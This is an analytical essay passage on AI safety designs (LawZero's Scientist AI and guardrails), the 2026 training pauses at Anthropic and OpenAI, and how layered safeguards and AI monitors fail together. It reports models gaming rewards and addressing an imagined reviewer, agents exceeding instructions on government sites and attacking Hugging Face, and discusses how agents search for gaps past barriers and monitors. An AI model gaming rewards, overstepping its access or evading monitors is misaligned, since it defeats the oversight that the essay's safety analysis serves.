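Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads the development of a predictor called Scientist AI. The name refers to an idealized scientist who tries to understand the world without steering it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the aim as pursuing intelligence while limiting affordances and goals.

Developers would begin by sorting the training data, a step called contextualization. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* counts measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code as facts, and treats everything else as a record that somebody said something. If a website states that a bank is sound, the data record only that the website said so, and the system has to estimate whether the claim is true. Ordinary language models learn to continue text as people would, so they can pick up human goals and deceptions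 along with human knowledge. Contextualization should prevent this by training the system to explain the text instead of imitating it.

The 2025 design then has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The weight of each theory *T*, given the data *D*, depends on how well it fits and how short it is:

weight of *T* ∝ 2<sup>−length of *T* in bits</sup> × probability of *D* if *T* is true

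The inference machine averages the theories' predictions by weight. If a simple theory and a longer one fit the data equally well, and the longer one takes three more bits to write down, the simple theory gets eight times the weight, or 8/9 against 1/9. If the simple theory implies that an action is harmless, while the longer one gives it a 90 percent chance of causing harm, the system reports a 10 percent risk. A system that relied on the best theory alone would report no risk. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average.

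Training must also satisfy consequence-invariance, which means it never rewards the system for what happens after people use its answers. The system can still predict those consequences if asked.

The same system can serve as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance of success at 55 percent. It then estimates how likely serious harm is if the user sees that answer, compared with the user getting no answer. If the answer would carry a 30 percent chance of harm, separate software withholds it. A guardrail on an agent would similarly estimate the risk of each proposed action and block those above a threshold.

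A guardrail leaves the agent's links to the world in place, so it loosens coupling much less than replacing the agent would. Small risks can also add up. If the guardrail's threshold is a one in 10,000 chance of harm and an agent takes 100,000 actions just below it, the company should expect about ten harmful events. The guardrail must therefore assess sequences of actions as well as single ones. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find a way around it.

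### What LawZero has done

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not decided what its product would be. In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Its first product will be a guardrail for other companies' models, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that it plans to demonstrate working products in 2027.

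So far its main result is a mathematical argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, its probability of causing a given serious harm would exceed a chosen threshold. They derive a limit on how likely training is to produce one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

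*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score equally well in training, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply this by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that *R* should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* should be small because training never rewards harmful outcomes. Both arguments are plausible, but the formula provides little assurance until somebody can estimate *R* and *C* for a real system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

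The argument also excludes honest mistakes, misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. These exclusions matter a great deal for Perrow's theory, because ordinary errors in several parts are enough to cause a system accident, without any hidden goals. The proof therefore addresses misalignment much better than it addresses system accidents.

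The experiment on LawZero's research page found that existing language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, but it does not test Scientist AI. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. For now, his confidence is based on theory, and the 2026 paper sets requirements for contextualization but does not give a finished method.

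### Can tools compete with agents?

Gwern argues that agents will beat tools on both cost and intelligence. The argument about cost uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. Human help can also lose its value. In chess contests that paired people with computers, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

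The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose what to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by choosing to only answer questions.

The argument about cost is strong wherever speed matters. The argument about intelligence is a weaker objection to non-agentic designs, because many of these choices happen inside a computer. A program can pick its own training examples without access to a bank account or somebody else's server. An agent that can behave like a tool isn't necessarily as safe as a tool, since its owner has to rely on it to hold back. Still, if the best way to learn is to experiment on the world, a predictor trained on fixed data will be at a disadvantage.

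### Adding a loop

Anyone who can run an answering model can easily turn it into an agent by adding tools and a short program that runs it in a loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do this with Scientist AI, deliberately or by accident. *Tools want to become agents* suggests that a tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal, and the AI itself is the most capable resource available, the best plan may be to let the AI act.

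Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail refuse dangerous requests, with security measures and laws to support it. These protections could work while the developer keeps the model on its own computers and controls who uses it. They would be much harder to enforce if somebody published or stole the model, because whoever ran it could leave out the guardrail. The model therefore stays disconnected from the world only if each operator keeps it that way.

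### Influence and hidden goals

A system can also affect the world through its answers alone. Suppose investors ask a predictor whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a high probability, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas the bank may survive if the published probability is low. Either forecast could turn out to be accurate, so training for accuracy does not determine which one the system gives.

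An online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, imagines a system that must eliminate a patient's disease at no cost, and does so by making a prediction so frightening that it drives the patient to death. One reply is that tools usually separate finding an answer from choosing how to present it, so they do not search for the wording with the greatest effect.

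For self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes the incentive to influence events, but a forecast about a bank run, for example, may be wrong once depositors read it. In the 2026 version, separate software that people can inspect uses stated rules to choose among the self-fulfilling answers. Somebody has to decide what the rules should favor, such as keeping banks open.

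Training for accurate prediction might itself produce goals. For example, a system rewarded for long-term accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable. Consequence-invariance rules out that reward, and the preference for short theories also helps to prevent hidden goals. Ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a hidden goal would cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024, unless those bits also helped to explain the data.

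*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. This argument applies mainly to training that rewards success at tasks, which Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. But Gwern points out that GPT-3 could imitate agents well even though it had only learned to predict text. Contextualization is meant to prevent such imitation, so the case for a predictor without goals depends heavily on a step that LawZero has not finished designing. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold beliefs that it cannot express in its explanations.

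The first guardrail may provide less protection than the full design. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing frontier model first and train a new system from scratch later. An adapted model could keep the tendencies that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. If it came from the same model as the agent it guards, the two could also share a flaw that makes both fail at once, known as a common-mode failure.

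### Fixing a software flaw

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. A coding agent reads the program, proposes a cause, changes the code, runs a test and tries again. If each round takes 30 seconds for the model and a minute for the test, and the agent needs 20 rounds, it finishes in 30 minutes.

A predictor cannot do this alone, because it only judges statements. In LawZero's design, a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator evaluates them. The generator might suggest that the shop resends a payment when the bank's confirmation is late, and the estimator might give this a 70 percent chance of being the cause. A human operator then makes the change, runs the test and enters the result. If these steps add four minutes to each round, the work takes 110 minutes, of which a faster model could save at most ten.

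The company could also let an agent work on a copy of the code in a sandbox, and have a programmer spend 20 minutes reviewing the finished change. The times in the table are illustrative.

| | Agent with live access | Agent in a sandbox, then review | Predictor with an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 110 minutes |
| What the model can change directly | The code and the live shop | A copy of the code | Nothing |
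| How test results reach the model | Automatically | Automatically | Through the operator |
| Main remaining hazards | A bad fix reaches customers before anyone reads it | A hole in the sandbox or a careless review | A wrong prediction or a careless operator |

If the flaw causes one double charge a minute, using the predictor instead of the agent with live access results in 80 more double charges. That is a modest harm to accept if it prevents a bad fix from charging every customer twice. But the sandboxed agent offers much of the same protection in less than half the time. The predictor's main advantage over the sandboxed agent is that there is no agent to escape through a hole in the sandbox. This matters most when the model is capable enough to break out, or when the work is itself dangerous, as in tests of cyberattacks.

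The operator also has to understand the changes. Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and an operator who copies every suggestion into the live shop would delay changes without doing much to assess them. Removing the agent does not prevent misuse either, because a system that can find a flaw in the shop's software can also help somebody exploit it.

### What the demand for agents shows

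Companies and individuals have adopted agents widely since 2025, much as Gwern predicted. People evidently value having a task done for them more than advice on how to do it. Their choices are weaker evidence of how society should weigh the risks, because some of the harm falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

The adoption of agents also does not show that non-agentic systems would be unable to do the work, because customers have been choosing between agents and ordinary chatbots. Nobody has yet offered them a finished Scientist AI. A predictor might suit medical diagnosis or economic forecasting well, because a person has to make the final decision anyway. LawZero's first product, a guardrail for agents, will not test whether customers would accept a predictor instead of an agent, since only customers who keep running agents will need it.

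## Deliberate slowdowns

A developer can also leave a system's design alone and spend longer on each stage of its development so that safety work can keep up. People in the AI industry call this pacing, a term that also covers slowing a system's release for the same reason.

A new model goes through training, testing, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. Time between these stages is slack in Perrow's sense. If staff start using a model the day its training ends, any harmful behavior it has learned can affect the company's internal systems before testers find it. A month's delay gives testers time to find the problem and the company time to retrain the model. The delay doesn't make the model less complex, although researchers may use the time to learn more about how it works.

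Companies are also coupled to one another. When one releases a stronger model, its rivals may lose customers unless they respond quickly, so one company's haste can lead the others to shorten their testing. With slack between competitors, a company could hold back a model it had doubts about without losing its place in the market.

### Kinds of slowdown

When a company pauses a training run, it stops developing one model, but its existing models stay in use and its other research continues. In a staged release, the company gives a new model to selected users first. If it withholds the model, nobody outside the company gets it, but the company's staff and agents may keep using it.

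Coordinated pacing slows several companies at once, by agreement or by law. A moratorium stops a class of work for everyone, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. For example, a 2023 open letter called for a six-month halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

The condition for resuming work distinguishes a delay from temporary abandonment better than length does. A slowdown is a delay if the owner has said what must change before work resumes and people know how to make that change. It becomes temporary abandonment when people stop the whole activity and nobody knows how to meet the condition. For example, a year's halt to install better sandboxes would be a delay. Hundreds of public figures have called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That ban would be temporary abandonment of superintelligence, because nobody can say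 when scientists will agree, but it would leave today's models in use.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work in 2026. Most of these pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for success. The details come mostly from Anthropic's August account of its security work and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

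| Company and date | What stopped | Length | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | One training run, which went back to an earlier saved copy | Three days of training discarded | Changes to the training environments |
| Anthropic, April | All changes to training environments | About a month | A rebuilt system and a new review process |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | A monitor that blocks attempts to escape |
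| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | Better evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its latest models | About four weeks | Tighter security and no internet access during frontier training |

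In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also found that it could earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Staff returned to a copy saved before it had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. Saved copies provide slack, because a company that notices a problem early loses only a few days by going back.

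The April freeze dealt with flawed training environments that Anthropic's reviewers had not kept up with. The company had also accidentally rewarded or penalized some models for their written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is really doing. The freeze stopped changes to the environments but not necessarily training itself. Staff used the month to rebuild the underlying software, set a common specification for environments and rewards, and test the existing ones. They flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair.

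Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria make it harder to end a slowdown simply because people are tired of it.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments while it built a monitor for them. The design had to avoid rewarding models for evading the monitor. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an improved monitor.

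After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. The two-week training pause gave staff time to strengthen the research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend monitoring. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned its network controls so that a single breach should not open a path to the internet.

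The new monitoring also makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff had let the evaluation continue after an alert. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

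OpenAI's existing safety policy also contributed to the slowdown. The company had found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the policy required OpenAI to pause development at that threshold, and this was the first time it had paused any development over safety. Much of the work on Astra remained paused until staff could move it to more secure environments.

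OpenAI paused training again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. OpenAI resumed on October 23, after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The second pause suggests that two weeks had not been enough to find all the problems, but it does not prove that the first pause failed, because the incidents had happened during the summer and some may have predated the new safeguards.

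The companies also delayed some releases without abandoning the models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's delay and notes that Anthropic had released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model in June. OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by November.

### Pacing one company or the whole field

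Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field. The first is a series of decisions to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. The second means establishing processes that keep competitors from racing to lower standards. All the pauses in the table are of the first kind. Anthropic says the second requires coordination between government and industry that outsiders can understand and verify.

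A company can revise its own rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened the language in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. OpenAI's commitment led to a pause, but the company then announced it would revise the policy.

Outsiders may also not know what a company has paused. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training environments. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing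 across the frontier" and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI later banned internet access during frontier training, which partly addresses his criticism.

Employees of several AI companies had asked for the second kind of pacing on July 28, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter. By August 12 it had 1,376 signatures, at least a quarter of them anonymous (Deseret News, 2026).

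*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter's signers wanted the means to slow development if it ever became necessary. People who disagree about whether to slow down now could therefore sign the same letter. Deseret News summarized the letter as a broader request to slow down until people can control the models.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, though "progress will still seem fast". According to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), only the first of his plan's three steps was a commitment by Anthropic, which would let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two steps depended on everyone else.

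In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole field. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors with little human help.

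### Progress during the slowdown

Anthropic's progress nevertheless accelerated. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR reviewed internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR found that Anthropic had apparently made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before that.

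METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation for the current acceleration. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the measured speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress may also be slower on tasks that are harder to define and grade. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

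Even so, if the estimate is roughly right, the pauses offset only part of the acceleration. A company that stops all progress for six weeks of a year and works at twice its earlier pace for the other 46 still makes 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate. At 1.4 times the old pace, it makes about 64 weeks' worth, and the six weeks cancel the acceleration only if the new pace is about 1.1 times the old one. The real pauses were also partial, since the companies continued other work. Anthropic's freeze in April and its pause after July both fell within the year in which METR found that progress had doubled. The pauses may have made training safer, but they evidently did not restore the earlier pace.

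The acceleration also tightens the coupling between stages. If staff use a new model to build the next one, internal use feeds back into training, and a flaw in one model could affect its successor before the public has seen either. Withholding a release does not break this loop. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

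Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR had agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

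*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and the companies have struggled to contain such models in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and nobody has counted how many employees hold each view, so the report is better evidence of a serious dispute than of what most staff believe.

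One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse of those models, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a developer's own tests. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work, a delay that adds slack earlier in the process.

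### What a pause can accomplish

A pause does not by itself change a system's architecture. Suppose a company creates 100 training environments a day, can check only 80, and has a backlog of 2,400. If it stops creating new ones for 30 days, reviewers can clear the backlog. But if it then resumes at the old rates, the backlog grows by 20 a day and returns to 2,400 after 120 days. The pause has a lasting effect only if staff use it to find ways to check faster, create fewer environments, or make each one less likely to be faulty.

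Anthropic's April freeze and OpenAI's pauses at least partly meet this test, because both companies changed their systems before resuming. They used the pauses more to redesign than to do the same thing more slowly. The quality of the changes is harder to judge, because each company decided for itself when it was ready to resume.

A company that pauses alone may also lose ground to less careful competitors. If those competitors then take the lead, the pause could make the whole field less safe. How much a pause matters depends on the size of the company's lead. Four weeks matter little to a company that is six months ahead, but could erase a one-month lead. The summer of 2026 was a mild test, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training within a short period and neither gave the other a clear chance to pull ahead. Longer pauses would be harder to sustain, especially now that Anthropic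 answers to public shareholders.

Governments face the same problem. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because he wanted to keep its lead over China. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, agrees that one company's temporary pause is not enough. He told Axios that governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous systems and redirect development toward controllable tools.

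Coordination would reduce the fear of falling behind, but only if each side can verify that the others are complying. How easily they can do so depends on what they agree to limit. Inspectors with access to a company's computers could probably tell whether a particular large training run had stopped. A limit on the speed of progress is much harder to check. If a treaty capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate, METR's estimates for Anthropic would fall both above and below the limit, even though METR had 11 weeks of unusually good access. The public could not check compliance either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

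Competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which may be why Anthropic calls for a "lawful" mechanism and wants governments involved.

The remaining objection is that progress might jump when a pause ends. Companies could keep buying chips and developing new methods during the pause, then use them all at once. If the computing power available for a training run doubles every six months, a company that waits a year could train its next model with four times as much as its last. The company could have trained a model that large by then without pausing, but by pausing it would have skipped an intermediate model in which it might have discovered a new danger on a smaller scale.

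The accumulation of chips during a pause is a serious concern for a long moratorium but a minor one for the pauses of 2026. At the same rate of growth, four weeks adds only about 11 percent to the available computing power. METR's finding also suggests that companies could use their existing models to prepare better training methods during the pause, so these could accumulate along with chips. A moratorium that restricted only large training runs would not prevent that work.

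Developers can reduce the jump by resuming in steps. In August OpenAI trained smaller models to study their behavior and test its safeguards before deciding whether to begin its largest run. A law could require similar steps by limiting how much larger each run may be than the last one that passed its safety tests.

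## Whether safeguards add complexity and whether cut links return

Two objections apply to every measure described so far. One is that safeguards are new parts, which can fail or interact with the rest of the system in unplanned ways. The other is that removed links tend to come back, because an agent finds another route, its owner restores the access, or a company uses the added safety to run faster.

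### Safeguards that cause accidents

Perrow used the Fermi reactor, a demonstration plant in Michigan, to show how a safeguard can cause an accident. Its builders had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow argued more broadly that redundancy, which means having several parts or people do the same job in case one fails, makes a system more complex and encourages people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues, who criticize much of his theory, call this argument "very compelling".

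The Boeing 737 MAX is a more recent case. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing put larger engines on an old airframe and added software, called MCAS, to compensate for the changed handling. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft but let it depend on a single sensor. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two airliners, and both crashed. A second sensor might have prevented both crashes, so the case is weak evidence against redundancy, but it does show the danger of adding a corrective system to avoid a redesign.

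The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's argument to people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts told Congress that American nuclear plants needed more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan gave three reasons more guards might make a plant less secure. The guards could share a weakness, such as an alarm they all relied on, which a guard secretly working for the attackers could disable. Each guard might do less because the others were there, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who felt safer might take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

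Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared weaknesses. Matthew Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments show only that plants should think carefully about how many guards to use. They do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, as Sagan accepted. Bunn's reply seems right, and it applies to machines as well. Sagan's objection is a reason to expect less from each new safeguard than its designers promise, but not to conclude that it does more harm than good.

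Maas extended the objection to AI, warning that self-monitoring software, automatic fail-safes and tripwires (which react when an AI behaves in a certain way) all add interacting parts. These parts can fail quietly or react unexpectedly, and they can make it harder to find where a problem began. Knight Capital's main monitoring tool, for instance, lagged during heavy trading, when the firm most needed it.

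### Measures that remove links and measures that add parts

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as an engineering solution. This is a little unfair to Perrow, who also recommended redesign, but they are right that engineers can make a system safer by removing a hazard, simplifying the design or decoupling its parts, and that none of these has to add complexity. For example, a plug that fits only the correct socket prevents wiring mistakes without adding a device that could fail.

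Their list of good alternatives to redundancy also includes monitoring and interlocks, which are devices that block an action until some condition is met. Both of these add parts, so the reply does not cover everything on the list. It covers only some of the measures for AI too:

| Measure | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default | Links to outside systems | A network rule that somebody must configure |
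| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Secrets the agent could leak | Software that adds the key to each request |
| Retiring shared services | Routes between agents | Nothing |
| Least privilege | Links the task does not need | Permissions that somebody must keep up to date |
| Separate models with monitored links | Most links between parts | A gateway that all the models use |
| Predictor without tools | Direct links to the world | A person who carries out its suggestions |
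| Rate limit or delay | Nothing | A counter or timer |
| Automatic halt | Nothing | A measurement and a switch |
| Human checkpoint | Nothing | A prompt and a reviewer |
| AI monitor or guardrail | Nothing | Another model, with flaws of its own |
| Pause in development | Nothing | Time |

The objection is weakest against measures that mainly remove things, because an absent connection cannot malfunction. It is stronger against limits, halts, checkpoints and monitors, but how much stronger depends on what happens when the added part fails. If the software behind a checkpoint crashes, the agent waits and the owner loses some time. If a monitor crashes, the agent carries on unmonitored, unless the developer has made each action depend on a signal from the monitor. Simple parts are also easier to trust, because an engineer can thoroughly test a counter but not a language model.

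### When two layers fail together

The case for several layers of protection depends on the layers failing separately. If two layers each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 percent of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply or a mistake in the instructions for both. The shared cause alone makes both layers fail 0.1 percent of the time. Each layer also fails separately 0.9 percent of the time, and these separate failures coincide in about 0.008 percent of cases:

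0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

The two layers therefore fail together about eleven times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. A third layer with the same weakness hardly helps:

| | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth of failures share a cause | About 1 in 925 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The company would gain much more by removing the shared cause than by adding the third layer.

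Layers can also fail together without sharing any equipment, simply because they find the same cases hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from earlier research on software reliability. It gives the chance that one program introduces a flaw and another fails to notice it:

chance of both = (average rate of flaws × average rate of misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two programs' failure rates rise and fall together from task to task. Suppose both programs are perfect on 90 percent of tasks, but each fails one time in ten on the remaining 10 percent. Each program's average failure rate is then 1 percent, and multiplying the averages gives a joint failure rate of 0.01 percent. But all the failures occur on the hard tasks, where both programs fail together one time in a hundred. The true joint failure rate is a hundredth of 10 percent, or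 0.1 percent, and the covariance accounts for nine tenths of it.

Programs written by AI agents do fail together in this way. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defense program. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of their programs passed an entrance test, and the researchers ran each on a million cases. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the instructions that were ambiguous or especially difficult.

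Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and let each group decide by majority vote. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, but the group average would have been below one if failures had been independent. About two thirds of the groups (11,844 of 17,296) had no failures. The rest averaged about 416, slightly worse than the average single program. Someone choosing three programs could not tell which kind of group they had without testing it.

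### AI monitors that resemble the agents they watch

An AI monitor may share many weaknesses with the agent it watches, since both are usually language models trained on much the same public text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or basic architecture.

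Models also tend to grade models like themselves leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' answers to difficult questions. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model from Meta 67 percent correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model 51 percent. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

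These studies tested older models on forecasts and exam questions, so they do not measure how often a monitor overlooks an agent that is leaving its sandbox. A monitor's task also differs from the agent's, which may make their errors less similar. But the findings give developers good reason to check whether a monitor shares its agent's errors. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in 1 percent of runs. Its monitor misses 1 percent of the violations that human testers invent, but 10 percent of those the agent commits, because it accepts the same mistaken reasoning. Violations then go unnoticed in 0.1 percent of runs, ten times as many as the human testers' cases would suggest. Ghanem proposes this comparison as a general test of independence, and a developer can run it before relying on a monitor.

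Ghanem argues that using another company's model as the monitor is only a partial solution, because companies train on overlapping data. A human reviewer also becomes less independent after reading the AI's verdict. Ordinary software with fixed rules fails for different reasons than a language model does, so a blocked network connection complements an AI monitor better than a second AI monitor would. However, a fixed rule protects only against the faults it covers. Ghanem adds that nobody has yet measured whether AI systems that write, defend and test the same software all fail together, so that part of the argument remains a hypothesis.

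Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for making models themselves safe. If ten methods each fail a tenth of the time, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model only pretending to share its developers' goals. The three methods that are easiest to add to current training, all of which rely on feedback or labels from people or other models, were vulnerable to the same five conditions. Another method, Scientist AI, was vulnerable to far fewer, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. These are the researchers' own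 judgments, which they call exploratory, and no experiment has confirmed them.

### Why removed links return

Engineers who remove a link between two parts of a reactor can expect it to stay removed, because the parts have no goals. An AI agent that has a goal can search for another route when a link is cut.

An agent that searches for gaps in a barrier is more likely to get through than a random fault is. Suppose a barrier has one gap among 1,000 possible routes. A random fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the gap. An agent that tries the routes one by one without repeating any is certain to find it, after about 500 attempts on average.

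Adding layers also protects less against an agent that can keep searching for a way through. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of getting past each of two barriers whenever it tries. If it had to pass both in a single attempt, it would need 10,000 attempts on average. But if it can stay where it is after passing the first barrier, it needs about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in all. A monitor that ends the run at the first breach removes this advantage, because the next run has to start from the beginning.

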